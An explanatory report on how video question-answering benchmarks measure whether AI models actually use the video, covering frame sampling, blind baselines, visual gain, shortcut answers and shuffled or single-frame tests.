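# Measuring whether video-understanding models watched what they describe

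## How a model receives a video, and what it means to have watched it

A video model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that takes in still frames from a video, text and sometimes the video's sound, and answers in text. People use video models to summarize lectures, search recordings and ask about footage they have no time to view. Researchers rate the models mainly through video question answering, in which a model answers questions about a video, usually by choosing among listed options. A high score suggests that a model watched the videos but does not prove it, because the wording of a question, the subtitles or general knowledge can be enough to find the right option. To tell whether a model watched or guessed, researchers first need to know what it received, which is usually much less than the whole video.

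### Frame sampling

Video commonly runs at 24 or more frames per second, so ten minutes contain at least 14,400 frames. Processing all of them takes too much computation, so software selects a limited number, a step known as frame sampling. Google sets the default for its Gemini models at one frame per second, which keeps 600 of those 14,400, and warns developers that this rate may miss details in rapid motion or quick scene changes. When a model accepts a video file directly, sampling still happens, but the provider does it instead of the user.

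Long videos usually also have a cap on the total number of frames. For models that don't accept video files, *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, sampled two frames per second, up to 500 frames. If a clip was longer than 250 seconds, the rate fell to 500 divided by its length in seconds, which kept the frames spread over the whole clip. In an hour-long video, the frames are then 7.2 seconds apart, and an action lasting half a second has about a 7% chance of appearing in one, compared with 50% at one frame per second. As Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) write in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, a survey of the field, "No encoder can recover an event from an unsampled frame."

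Evaluators also use different settings for different models. The table lists the settings used in *VideoNet* (2026), a dataset for recognizing specialized actions. The right-hand column shows what each setting would take from a ten-minute video.

| Model | Sampling setting | Frames from ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | evenly spaced, at most 48 | 48 |
| GPT-5 | 1 per second, at most 56 | 56 |
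| Molmo2 | 4 per second, at most 64 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 per second, at most 256 | 256 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 per second | 600 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2 per second | 1,200 |

Two models can therefore earn the same score from very different amounts of video. In its developers' own tests, Qwen3-VL, an open model from China, received up to 2,048 frames per video, while Gemini 2.5 Pro received at most 512, GPT-5 at most 256 and Claude Opus 4.1 at most 100. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) attributes the lower limits to resource and interface constraints and acknowledges that it cannot guarantee a fair comparison. Some evaluators get around such limits by combining several frames into one image. For videos longer than 80 seconds, *RVG-Bench* (2026), a test of locating events in video with sound, tiled every four consecutive frames into a two-by-two grid. It sent GPT-5.5 at most 50 of these grids,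 or 200 frames, with each frame filling a quarter of an image.

### From frames to tokens

A language model works on tokens, the small units into which software divides its input. For text these are words or pieces of words. For video, a component called a vision tokenizer has to produce them, and *Tokenize Moments, Not Frames* (2026) gives a compact account of how:

Z = Π(E(U(F)))

Here F stands for the sampled frames. The patch embedding U cuts them into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers. The vision encoder E processes these lists into features that represent what the picture contains, and the projector Π converts the features into Z, a sequence of visual tokens in a form the language model accepts. Some designs handle several consecutive frames as one unit. If T frames are grouped u at a time and each unit yields b tokens, the language model receives (T/u) × b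 tokens.

Gemini uses 66 tokens for a frame at low resolution and 258 otherwise, plus 32 tokens for each second of sound. An hour of video at one frame per second and 258 tokens per frame comes to 928,800 tokens before any sound, close to the limit of a model that can hold a million tokens. Google accordingly says such a model can process at most one hour of video at high resolution, or three hours at low resolution. Wu and colleagues point out that the same limited space must also hold the instructions, earlier dialogue and the answer, so designers choose between covering more of the video and keeping more detail in each frame. Strong compression can erase small objects and brief events even from sampled frames.

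The order of the frames shows which came first, but not how much time passed between them. Developers often add that information as text. The *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) explains that MOSS-VL places a text timestamp before every frame because its sampling rate varies with the amount of motion. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* also stated the number of frames, the effective rate and the duration in the prompt. Without such labels, a model would have to infer when an event happened from its place in the sequence.

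### Text, sound and what surrounds the video

The visual tokens then join the text prompt, which contains the question, any answer options and the instructions. Evaluators and products may also add subtitles, a full transcript, the title or the uploader's description. The model receives all of this as ordinary text, and any of it may contain the answer. Only some models also accept sound. In RVG-Bench, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash and Seed2.0-Lite received picture and sound, while Qwen3.8-Flash and Seed2.0-Pro received only the picture.

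Several leading models don't accept video. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists text and images as inputs and marks audio and video as unsupported. Anthropic's *Vision* guide for its Claude models covers still images, up to 600 per request for most models, and notes that Claude uses only the first frame of an animation. Developers usually work around this by extracting frames and sending them as images, as in OpenAI's worked example, *Processing and narrating a video with GPT-4.1-mini's visual capabilities* (2025). An agent, meaning a model that works in several steps with tools, can extract the frames itself, but it can also fetch a transcript without looking at any frames.

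Some products are designed to give the model only a video's transcript. Google's research tool Gemini Notebook imports only the caption text of a linked YouTube video and does not support videos without speech, according to the help page *Add or discover new sources for your notebook*.

In newer systems, the form in which the model receives a video can vary from case to case. Doshi and Lučić (2026), in *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini*, announced a mode in which the model requests stretches of a video as frames, sound or transcript, depending on the prompt. Google reports that this cuts token use by up to 88% on long videos, and plans to bring the mode to YouTube's "Ask YouTube" feature. Developers can check the log of a response for entries showing that the model loaded something. In Google's sample log, these entries contain an identifier and a signature but no field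 naming what came back, so a developer could not tell from them whether the model had received pictures or only words. The accompanying summaries of the model's reasoning do mention transcripts and frames, but they are the model's own account.

### Video question answering

*Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks* (Feng, Lai and colleagues, 2025) quotes a typical test item from Video-MME, one of the most widely used benchmarks: "What speed is displayed on the car dashboard in the video?" The options are 66, 55, 32 and 22 miles per hour. The model receives the frames, the question and the four options, and returns one letter. The benchmark's score is the percentage of items the model answers correctly.

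Six benchmarks come up repeatedly in research on whether models watch:

- NExT-QA has questions about why events happened and how they relate, on clips that average 44 seconds.
- EgoSchema uses first-person recordings in which the evidence for an answer is sparse.
- MVBench covers twenty kinds of task on short clips, 16 seconds on average, with an emphasis on change over time.
- Video-MME is a general test of perception and reasoning on videos of many subjects and lengths.
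- Video-MMMU tests expert-level reasoning about videos from several academic disciplines.
- MMVU has college-level questions that combine a video with specialist knowledge.

The last two are harder to interpret than the others because their questions require specialist knowledge, and a model with enough of it may need little from the video to answer them.

### Three meanings of "watched"

Suppose the dashboard reads 55 and a model picks that option. Saying that the model watched the video could mean any of three things, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

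Saying that a model watched a video could mean that the video reached the model, which this report calls delivery. Evaluators can establish delivery from logs if the logs record which frames went in, at what resolution, and with what text and sound. Delivery can be partial. A model may have received the opening minute but missed a dashboard shown later, or received the dashboard at a resolution too low to read.

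Having watched the video could also mean that the answer depended on it, so that the model would not have picked 55 with no video or with a dashboard reading 32. Neither one correct answer nor a log of delivery is enough to establish this. An evaluator has to change or remove the video and compare the answers. Wu and colleagues include this distinction in their ladder of evidence for claims about video models. Correct answers on clips are the lowest rung, and answers that depend on the video, in tests that control for other routes to the answer, are the next.

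Having watched a video could also mean that the model's account of what it saw is true. If the model adds that rain was falling on the windscreen, someone has to check the footage for rain. This check is separate from scoring the model's multiple-choice answer, because the letter it chooses doesn't describe what it saw.

The three can occur in almost any combination. A model may receive every frame and still guess. It may read the speed off the dashboard correctly and then invent the rain. It may receive only a transcript in which the driver mentions doing 55, give the right answer, and then describe the dial, which it never saw. Even a true account is possible without the video. *Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is asked what the cat in a video is doing, imagines typical cat behavior, and correctly answers that the cat is grooming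 itself.

### Chance accuracy, blind baseline and visual gain

Most tests of dependence start from three quantities. Chance accuracy is the score expected from picking options at random. With four options, as in Video-MME, it is 25%. Zhang and colleagues put it at 9.8% for Video-MMMU and 19.8% for the multiple-choice part of MMVU, so a score of 40% exceeds chance by a different amount on each benchmark. The blind baseline is the score a model gets from text alone, without the video. Visual gain is accuracy with the video minus accuracy without it, for the same model and questions.

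Take two models that both score 70% on a test with four options:

| | With video | Blind baseline | Visual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Model B | 70% | 30% | 40 points |

A leaderboard would rank models A and B as equals, but model A reaches most of its score without the video, while model B does little better than chance without it. The blind baselines can be roughly corrected for lucky guesses. If a model can answer a share k of the questions from text alone and picks at random among four options on the rest, its expected score without the video is k + (1 − k)/4. Model A's blind baseline of 60% then implies that it could answer about 47% of the questions from text alone. For model B, the figure is about 7%.

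Visual gain is limited by how many points a model has left to gain. Model A gained a quarter of the 40 points it had left and Model B gained 57% of its 70, so B still leads, but by a smaller ratio than in raw points. The gain is also a net figure, so ten points may mean ten newly right answers in a hundred and none newly wrong, or 25 newly right and 15 newly wrong. It includes the effect of everything the evaluator removed, so if subtitles disappear along with the frames, part of the "visual" gain may come from reading. And a correct blind answer does not prove that the model ignores the video when it has one, just as a person who already knows how a film ends can still watch it. It does prove that the question can't be used to tell whether that model watched the video.

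The language prior, meaning what a model expects from the words of a question and from general knowledge before any visual evidence, accounts for most of the gap between chance accuracy and the blind baseline. Feng and colleagues give an example from another Video-MME item, which asks in which event the oldest individual Olympic swimming champion in the video won gold. A model trained on enough sports history can pick the men's 50-meter freestyle without seeing the video. Questions that need only everyday knowledge have the same weakness. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the question asks where a person is pouring cooking oil, and a model can rule out the sink, the floor and the counter and choose the wok.

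A shortcut is any way of reaching the right answer without using the ability a test is supposed to measure. Examples include relying on a language prior and reading the answer in the subtitles. Whether a method counts as a shortcut depends on what is being tested. Reading subtitles is a shortcut in a test of whether the model can see, but subtitles are a good source for a user who wants to know what a lecturer said.

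### The same problem in image question answering

Researchers encountered these problems earlier with single images. In visual question answering, a task that became popular in the 2010s, a model answers a question about one picture. Zhang and colleagues trace the discovery of the problem to Goyal and colleagues, who showed that early models had learned to rely more on the text than on the picture. Some researchers responded by giving less weight in training to questions that a model could answer from text alone. Others changed the training objective to favor visual information. Feng and colleagues distinguish two ways in which answers leak in image tests: the question itself may supply enough information, or the model may have been trained on the same question and memorized the answer.

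Models can also sometimes guess the answers to video questions from the text alone, even though such questions should require combining information from many frames. Zhang and colleagues note that language priors in video tests received relatively little study, but test designers knew of the problem. Video-MME, for example, excludes questions that a leading model of the time could answer without the video. This filter removes only what that one model could guess, and by 2026 seven newer and older commercial models scored between 45% and 58% on Video-MME from the questions and options alone.

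## Blind tests: asking the questions without the video

In a blind test, evaluators rerun a benchmark with only its questions and answer options to measure the blind baseline. The test takes little computation because text requires far less than frames, and it works on any model that accepts a prompt. But the result depends heavily on how evaluators remove the video and how well the model guesses.

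### Three ways to remove the video

Evaluators can omit the video, replace it with black frames, or omit it and tell the model to guess. Omission alone can produce a misleadingly low score, because some models decline to answer without the video and a refusal counts as an error. Video-MME reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored below 15% without the video and took this as evidence that its questions required the video. Random guessing would have scored 25%, which suggests that the model often hadn't picked an option. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a prompt that said the video and subtitles were unavailable, asked for a best guess and forbade refusals. Gemini 1.5 Pro then scored 41.4%. A model that guesses on request isn't claiming to have seen the video, as it would be if it described footage it never received.

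Black frames preserve the usual form of the input, so the model still processes visual tokens, but they carry no useful information. *Addressing Blind Guessing* (Loginova, Shekhar and colleagues, 2024) tested three older video models, Video-LLaMA, Video-LLaVA and SeViLA, with black frames and ten other changes to the video, the question or the options. When a necessary part of the input was missing, Video-LLaMA and Video-LLaVA strongly favored the second option and largely ignored the last ones, while SeViLA spread its choices almost evenly over the five options of NExT-QA. Researchers still use black frames, for example in a comparison of twenty models from ten architecture families.

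A model that tends to pick the same answer position can distort a blind baseline. If it always picks the second option, it scores 25% when the right answers are spread evenly over four positions, and 40% when 40% of them are placed second. Even if it scores 25%, the text could still contain clues that a better guesser would use. Evaluators can detect this habit by repeating each question with the options in a different order. When Zhang and colleagues did this with Gemini 3.1 Pro on a set of training questions, its results agreed across orders 97% of the time, so position probably explains little of that model's blind success.

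### How many questions models answer from text alone

Zhang and colleagues gave seven commercial models only the questions and options of Video-MME, Video-MMMU and MMVU. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on all three, with 58.2% on Video-MME, though some of its right answers must have been luck. The correction for lucky guesses, written for any blind score p and chance accuracy c, gives the share k of questions that a model can answer from text alone:

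k = (p − c)/(1 − c)

For Gemini 3.1 Pro on Video-MME, the corrected share k is (0.582 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or about 44% of the questions. The table gives each model's blind score in percent, with the corrected share in brackets.

| Model | Video-MME | Video-MMMU | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance accuracy | 25.0 | 9.8 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4o | 47.0 (29) | 38.6 (32) | 46.6 (33) |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.2 (27) | 37.9 (31) | 53.3 (42) |
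| GPT-5 | 48.2 (31) | 41.0 (35) | 57.1 (47) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.7 (30) | 44.3 (38) | 55.4 (44) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.3 (35) | 52.7 (48) | 61.0 (51) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.3 (38) | 52.7 (48) | 60.6 (51) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2 (44) | 61.1 (57) | 63.4 (54) |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can answer 40% to 60% of the questions in these benchmarks from text alone, but they count all correct answers, including lucky guesses. Correcting for guessing lowers the range to roughly 27% to 57%, which is still a large part of each test. No model exceeds 50% on Video-MME after the correction.

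The correction is approximate because it assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random among all the options. A model that could rule out two of the four options on every question, and then picked at random between the other two, would score 50% on average. The formula would give k as one third, although the model knew none of the answers outright. Tempting wrong options can make k too low, because they can pull a model's score below chance on the questions it doesn't know. The corrected figure therefore summarizes how much the text reveals about the answers, but it doesn't identify which questions a model could answer.

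Zhang and colleagues extended the test to 17 models, four of which were language models with no visual ability. One of these, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 45.0% on Video-MME. A leaderboard based on this benchmark would have ranked it above two older video models that had the video, Video-LLaVA at 39.9% and Chat-UniVi-V1.5 at 40.6%.

Blind scores also rise as models improve. The open model Qwen2.5-VL averaged 39.2% across the three benchmarks with 7 billion parameters, 46.0% with 32 billion and 48.1% with 72 billion. Some of the progress on these benchmarks may therefore come from better guessing. Zhang and colleagues found that visual gain often stayed flat or shrank in larger and newer models, although some shrinkage is expected when a higher blind score leaves fewer points to gain. They also note that benchmark questions may have leaked into training data. A blind test can't distinguish answers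 a model reasoned out from answers it memorized.

### How the text gives the answer away

Zhang and colleagues identify four common ways in which a model can find the right option without the video:

- The wording may point to it. One question asks how a cookie changes after someone decorates it, and an option says it becomes more colorful. In a Video-MME question about a location, the wrong options are plain places such as "under a car", while the right one is the back of a Spider-Man with four robotic arms.
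- General knowledge may supply it. A person descending a cliff probably relies on a rope. This was the most common route in Video-MMMU and MMVU.
- Elimination may leave only one sensible option. If someone hits a car with a hammer, demonstrating how solid the car is makes more sense than the other purposes on offer.
- The model may imagine a scene that happens to match. Asked why a man is angry, a model can invent a conversation in which a woman called him "moonpie" and be right.

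The last route depends partly on luck, because nothing in the question establishes what the woman said. The other three are more reliable, and a model gets better at them as its knowledge and reasoning improve.

Answers that repeat across a benchmark can also help a blind model. Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues (2026) found in *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* that one answer phrase was correct 234 times in MM-AU, a benchmark about traffic accidents. A model that sees each question separately can't count how often a phrase is right, but if it happens to find that phrase plausible, it can score repeatedly by choosing it. The same preference can also mislead. On another MM-AU question, every blind model chose a very similarly worded option that was wrong.

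The way people produce questions probably contributes. Filming and annotating new material is expensive, so developers often have a language model write the questions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these questions carry over the language model's own patterns. As evidence, they report how often Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered questions from a large training set without seeing the videos or images. In ten attempts at each question, it was right at least once on 74.5% of the video questions and 33.4% of the image questions. Random guessing among four options would achieve this on 94% of questions, so the first figure is less striking than it looks. The model was right all ten times on 7.1% of the video questions and 1.0% of the image questions, which is a stricter and more informative measure.

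### When the video adds nothing or lowers the score

Specialist benchmarks might be safer, since a model can't know from general knowledge how a particular accident happened. Korkut and colleagues tested this on four traffic-accident benchmarks. They measured visual gain and the Blind Gap, which is the blind baseline minus chance accuracy. This difference is the numerator in the correction for lucky guesses. The table shows averages for four open video models, which received 16 frames per video when tested with video.

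| Benchmark | Blind baseline (%) | With video (%) | Blind Gap (points) | Visual gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-AU | 53.3 | 48.6 | 33.3 | −4.6 |
| VRU-Accident | 46.9 | 62.6 | 21.9 | 15.7 |
| SUTD-TrafficQA | 30.9 | 42.7 | 5.9 | 11.8 |
| AccidentBench | 30.0 | 33.1 | 4.7 | 3.1 |

The two measures need to be read together. VRU-Accident has the largest visual gain even though models can guess many of its answers. On AccidentBench, models can guess few answers, but the video doesn't help them much either, so a small Blind Gap doesn't show that a model is watching. SUTD-TrafficQA comes closest to what a test of watching needs, because models can guess few of its answers and clearly do better with the frames.

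On MM-AU, removing the video raised the accuracy of all four models by 0.2 to 9.5 points. A text-only language model, Qwen 2.5 14B, scored 51.5%, higher than any of the four scored with the video. To check whether 16 frames had been too few, Korkut and colleagues tested one of the four, InternVL2.5-8B, with 8, 64 and 256 frames. Its accuracy fell with each increase.

Visual gain is a net figure, so a negative value means that more answers changed for the worse than for the better, not that the models ignored the video. The frames may have drawn the models away from the option their language prior favored without showing clearly enough which option was right.

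Sheikholeslami, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *DementiaCare-Bench*, found a similar pattern in stronger models. Their benchmark contains 2,023 questions about 94 clips from training videos for caregivers, in which actors play people with dementia. They tested twelve models without frames and with six frame counts from 8 to 128. These four had the highest blind baselines:

| Model | Blind baseline (%) | Best score with frames (%) | Visual gain (points) |
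|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 84.8 | 85.1 | +0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.7 | 83.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 83.6 | 81.8 | −1.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 82.3 | 82.1 | −0.2 |

The comparison favors the video because it sets one blind score against the best of six scores with frames, yet the four models showed no measurable gain. Keye-VL-8B and MiniCPM-V-2.6 gained the most, 12.5 and 6.7 points, and also had the lowest blind scores. Sheikholeslami and colleagues attribute the larger gains to these models' more limited knowledge, which left more for the frames to contribute. A larger gain from frames therefore doesn't mean that a model is better at using the video.

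The high scores came from questions that can be answered from general knowledge or from their wording. Without any frames, Qwen3-VL-32B answered every question about clinical safety correctly, since these are about what a caregiver should do in principle. It scored 94% on questions about a person's attributes, because the wording includes the attribute. But it scored 50%, which is chance, on a two-option question about whether the caregiver in the clip had responded appropriately. Many of the clips come in pairs that show a poor and a good response to the same incident, so the wording of that question doesn't reveal the answer.

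The designers intended 77.7% of the questions to require frames in the right order and only 12.4% to be answerable from text. They then gave each question to GPT-4o with no frames, with one frame, with shuffled frames and with ordered frames, and recorded the least input it needed to answer correctly in all five attempts. By that measure, 34.8% required ordered frames and 49.8% required no frames. A model had written the questions from text records of the clips, and Sheikholeslami and colleagues observe that questions written from text tend to be answerable from text.

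Using GPT-4o to filter the questions limits what the benchmark can show about better models. The designers discarded every question that GPT-4o couldn't answer even with ordered frames, and these may have included the ones on which a model with better vision would have gained most from the video.

### Why a low blind score may not be reassuring

A blind score near chance suggests that a benchmark's questions are hard to guess only if the blind model is good at guessing. For *SuperMemory-VQA*, Alam, Siam and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,853 questions about 52.9 hours of everyday life that ten people recorded with camera glasses. In the blind test, they gave Qwen3-8B, a small language model, the 1,017 questions about one participant. It answered 242 correctly, or 23.8%, against 25% by chance. They conclude that the text leaks very little information.

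That conclusion holds for Qwen3-8B, but other models may find clues that it missed. On Video-MMMU, Zhang and colleagues measured blind scores of 29.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is similar in size to Qwen3-8B, and 61.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, given the same text. The best result on SuperMemory-VQA, 61.0%, came from Gemini 3 Flash with a retrieval system. To measure how much the recordings contributed to that result, an evaluator would have to run Gemini 3 Flash blind too, rather than rely on Qwen3-8B's score.

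The answer options may also have lowered the blind score. Every question in SuperMemory-VQA includes an option saying that the question is unanswerable. That is a reasonable choice for a model without the recording, but it is wrong whenever the recording contains the answer. If Qwen3-8B chose it often, that partly explains its low score, much as refusals lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on Video-MME. The accuracy figure alone doesn't show how often Qwen3-8B chose it.

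Removing the answer options is a stronger defense. *Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 questions about brief events, such as how many shots a player fires or which button someone clicks. For 764 of them, the model has to write its own answer, which a language model compares with a reference answer. Without the video, six models scored between 1.3% and 11.0% on these open-ended questions and between 10.1% and 26.6% on the 236 multiple-choice questions.

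Without the video, four of the six models scored below 3% on the open-ended questions, so they could guess almost none of the answers. Their scores are close to the error rate of the scoring, since the language model that graded the answers accepted between 1.1% and 2.1% of those that human annotators considered wrong.

The usual 25% baseline doesn't apply to the multiple-choice scores, because Liu and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right option in every order they tried, with as many orders as options. On a four-option question, a model that picks at random each time has a 0.4% chance of passing. A model with an arbitrary but consistent preference for one option, wherever it appears in the list, has a 25% chance. Scores between 10% and 27% could therefore come from real clues or merely from such preferences.

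The two formats used different questions, so format alone doesn't explain the gap between them. The designers used multiple choice where a free answer would have been hard to standardize. They also rejected questions that a viewer could answer without seeing the key moment, which should have lowered blind scores in both formats.

When a model's full score is low, even a low blind score can be a large part of it. On all 1,000 questions, MiMo-V2.5 scored 22.1% with the video and 12.7% without it, so its blind score was more than half its full score. For Seed-2.0-Mini, the figures were 27.8% and 6.9%. All six models scored lower without the video, by 9.4 to 20.9 points, which is good evidence that the footage contributed to their answers.

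These benchmarks are hard to rank because the models, prompts and scoring rules differ. A fair ranking needs the same protocol for all of them, as in an audit that reports blind results for 115 benchmarks.

### Training on questions that need the video

Training models on questions they can guess may teach them to guess. Zhang and colleagues tested a simple remedy called VidGround. They gave GPT-5-mini only the text of Video-R1-260K, a set of 263,071 training questions about videos and images, and it answered 30.9% correctly. They removed those questions and used the remaining 69.1% to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that gets a higher reward. The table shows the model's average score on Video-MME, Video-MMMU and MMVU.

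| Frames per video | Before this training (%) | Trained on all the data (%) | Trained on the filtered 69.1% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 54.6 | 52.0 | 56.8 |
| 32 | 56.1 | 53.9 | 58.5 |
| 64 | 57.2 | 53.3 | 59.5 |

The headline improvement of up to 6.2 points is the difference between the last two columns at 64 frames. Most of this difference comes from training on all the data, which lowered the model's score by 3.9 points. Training on the filtered data raised the score by 2.3 points over the model before this training. The filter may not explain the whole difference, because the scores for training on all the data are those of Video-R1, an earlier model whose recipe also included a stage of supervised training.

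It is less clear that the trained model relies more on the video. If it does, it should improve most on the questions that GPT-5-mini couldn't answer blind. On those questions, the model gained 2.3, 3.2 and 1.6 points at the three frame counts, compared with 2.2, 2.4 and 2.3 on the full benchmarks. Only the result at 32 frames clearly fits. A blind test of the trained model would be more direct, since its visual gain should have grown if it relies more on the video.

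The filter also depends on which model does the guessing. Zhang and colleagues point out that, without the video, Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed 85% of the questions that GPT-5-mini had failed. But Qwen failed 75.5% of all the questions, so the agreement is only moderately higher than it would be if the two models' failures were unrelated. Between them, Qwen and Gemini 3.1 Pro could answer about a fifth of the questions that GPT-5-mini's filter had kept.

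Sheikholeslami and colleagues tried another remedy on Qwen3-VL-32B. They showed it each training question twice, once with frames from the right clip and once with frames from an unrelated clip. For the unrelated clip, the correct response was that the visual evidence was insufficient. After 1,940 such examples, the model's visual gain on 297 held-out questions rose from −3.3 to +4.5 points. About seven-eighths of that change came from questions that GPT-4o could answer from text alone. On these, frames lowered the original model's accuracy by 9.9 points but the trained model's by only 1.7, so the training helped mainly by reducing the harm from frames.

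### Could the model have looked anyway?

The main objection to blind tests is that a model may find an answer by watching the video even when it could have guessed it. Zhang and colleagues divide each benchmark score into the part a model gets from text alone and the gain from adding the video, and conclude that most of the performance comes from language priors. This conclusion assumes that a model given the video still guesses whenever it can.

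A model's scores with and without the video put bounds on the share of questions where the video turned a wrong answer into a right one. If the model scores v with the video and b without it, that share is at least v − b and at most the smaller of v and 1 − b. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 62.3% on Video-MME with 64 frames and 39.2% blind, so the video corrected its answer on at least 23.1% of the questions and perhaps on as many as 60.8%. Comparing the answers question by question would give the exact share, but would still leave out questions the model guessed correctly without the video and answered correctly by watching it.

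DementiaCare-Bench provides good evidence for the objection. On the 297 held-out questions, the original Qwen3-VL-32B scored 83.6% blind and 80.4% with 32 frames, which looks like a model with no use for the video. The results by type of question show otherwise:

| What GPT-4o needed to answer | Blind baseline (%) | Best score with frames (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 92.2 | 82.3 |
| One frame or shuffled frames | 20.9 | 74.1 |
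| Ordered frames | 55.3 | 72.7 |

The model did much better with the frames on questions that needed them. It did worse with them on the guessable questions, which made up most of the set, and those losses canceled the gains in the overall figure. Visual gain depends on the mix of questions as well as the model, so a value near zero doesn't show that the model never uses the frames.

The objection also applies to repairing a benchmark by deleting guessable questions, because this removes questions that models guessed by luck along with those that really leak their answers. If a blind model picked at random among four options, deleting every question it got right would remove a quarter of them, even if they all required the video. With three such models, deleting every question that at least one got right would remove 58%. In Zhang and colleagues' training data, a filter that kept 61.1% of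 the questions led to slightly better scores than one that kept 56.2%. This may reflect a drawback of strict filtering, although the smaller amount of data could also explain the difference.

Korkut and colleagues propose a graded alternative, the Shortcut Score:

S = T − V

T is high when text-only language models confidently choose the right answer. V is the average increase in the probability that video models assign to the right answer when they have the video, divided by 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of options. Suppose a question has four options, and a video model gives the right one a probability of 35% without the video and 95% with it. The model may well choose correctly both times, in which case a simple filter would delete the question. But V is 0.60/0.75, or 0.8, so even if T were 0.5, S would be −0.3. Korkut and colleagues keep every question with a score of 0.1 or less, so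 they would keep this one.

They tested the filter on LLaVA-OneVision, which they had not used for the filtering. Its visual gain rose from −0.2 to 7.4 points on MM-AU and from 12.9 to 25.5 on VRU-Accident. They also report that deleting every question answered correctly without the video gave strongly negative gains, −19.9 and −10.7 points, and conclude that simple deletion removes questions on which the video helps. But by their own definition of visual gain, their accuracy figures imply gains of about +8.6 and +30.6 points for simple deletion, slightly better than the Shortcut Score achieved. The better argument for the graded Shortcut Score is that it keeps more questions, 4,088 of the 6,000 in VRU-Accident compared with 2,709 for simple deletion.

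The objection therefore refutes the claim that models don't look at the video, but the benchmark scores are still flawed because they include the guessable questions. Questions that no model can guess are better evidence of watching, but they may still be answerable from very little of the video. On DementiaCare-Bench, GPT-4o could answer some of the questions it had failed without the video when given a single frame.

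## Tests with part of the video: one frame, captions, shuffled frames and matched pairs

A blind test compares the full video with no video at all. Evaluators can also remove only part of the video to find out what a model took from it. A single frame keeps the appearance of people, objects and places at one moment. Shuffled frames keep everything the sampled frames show but lose the order of events. Captions in place of frames keep only what someone put into words. A matched pair uses two complete videos that look almost the same but have different answers to the same question, so a model can't get both right from the appearance they share.

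### What a model can answer from one frame

Researchers knew by 2022 that models could often answer questions about a video from a single frame. Lee (2026), in *Accuracy Without Grounding*, credits Buch and colleagues with showing this for many video question answering datasets, and Lei and colleagues with showing a single-frame bias in models that learn from video and text.

MVBench, with its twenty tasks about change over time, should have been harder to answer this way. Cores, Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024), in *TVBench*, gave GPT-4o one random frame from each MVBench video, and it scored 47.8%, compared with 27.3% for random guessing. They also compared three kinds of input on four of the tasks, where random guessing would average 23.8%:

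| Model | One random frame (%) | Shuffled frames (%) | Ordered frames (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57.0 | 64.3 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4o | 62.8 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| Tarsier-34B | 46.0 | 62.0 | 64.3 |

Shuffling the frames made little difference, and GPT-4o did slightly better with them out of order. Over all twenty tasks, shuffling lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score by 3.8 points and Tarsier-34B's by 6.4.

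Cores and colleagues attribute the single-frame scores to spatial bias, meaning that a still picture is enough to answer the question. The text may also account for part of these scores. On questions about scene transitions, GPT-4o scored 84% from one frame, but Lee's three main models scored 62%, 66% and 86% on the same task with black frames. An evaluator can tell what the frame contributed only by subtracting the same model's blind baseline from its single-frame score.

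Cores and colleagues built a replacement, TVBench, which uses question templates instead of questions written by a language model. A viewer can rule out its wrong options only by following events through time. Text-only models, single-frame models and most video models of 2024 scored about as well as random guessing. Qwen2-VL and Tarsier clearly did better, and their scores dropped significantly when the researchers shuffled or reversed the videos.

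Reversing a video should lower the accuracy of a model that relies on direction more than shuffling its frames does. Shuffling removes information about direction, so the model's accuracy should fall toward chance. A reversed video shows the opposite direction, so the model should choose the opposite answer, and its accuracy may fall below chance.

### Sorting questions by whether they need the order

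Feng and colleagues developed VBenchComp, a procedure that sorts a benchmark's questions by what GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro need to answer them:

1. If both models answer correctly without the video, the question counts as answerable from text.
2. If both answer correctly with ordered frames and after each of two random shuffles, it counts as semantic, because the content of the frames is enough.
3. If at least one model answers correctly with ordered frames but fails after shuffling, it counts as temporal.
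4. All remaining questions go into a group called "others", which includes those too hard for both models.

The table shows results for four of the seven benchmarks they sorted. LVBench, which consists of very long videos, had the largest temporal share of the seven, and NExT-QA had the smallest.

| Benchmark | Text (%) | Semantic (%) | Temporal (%) | Others (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 34.8 | 37.6 | 8.8 | 18.8 |
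| EgoSchema | 26.6 | 36.4 | 9.0 | 28.0 |
| Video-MME | 31.2 | 30.0 | 13.7 | 25.1 |
| LVBench | 9.0 | 20.7 | 22.9 | 47.3 |

The true share of questions that need the frame order could be higher or lower. A model can answer correctly by luck with ordered frames and then miss after shuffling. If both models guessed at random among four options, a question would still land in the temporal group at least 24% of the time. But questions that need the order and that both models got wrong are in the "others" group. With newer models, some questions would fall into different groups.

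Comparisons between models are also less reliable when a group contains few questions. On EgoSchema, Qwen2-VL-7B beat LLaVA-Video-7B by 65.8% to 61.8%, and Feng and colleagues attribute almost all of that lead to questions answerable from text. They add that Qwen2-VL-7B did worse on the temporal questions, scoring 37.8% against 46.7%. But EgoSchema has only 45 temporal questions, so the gap is four answers.

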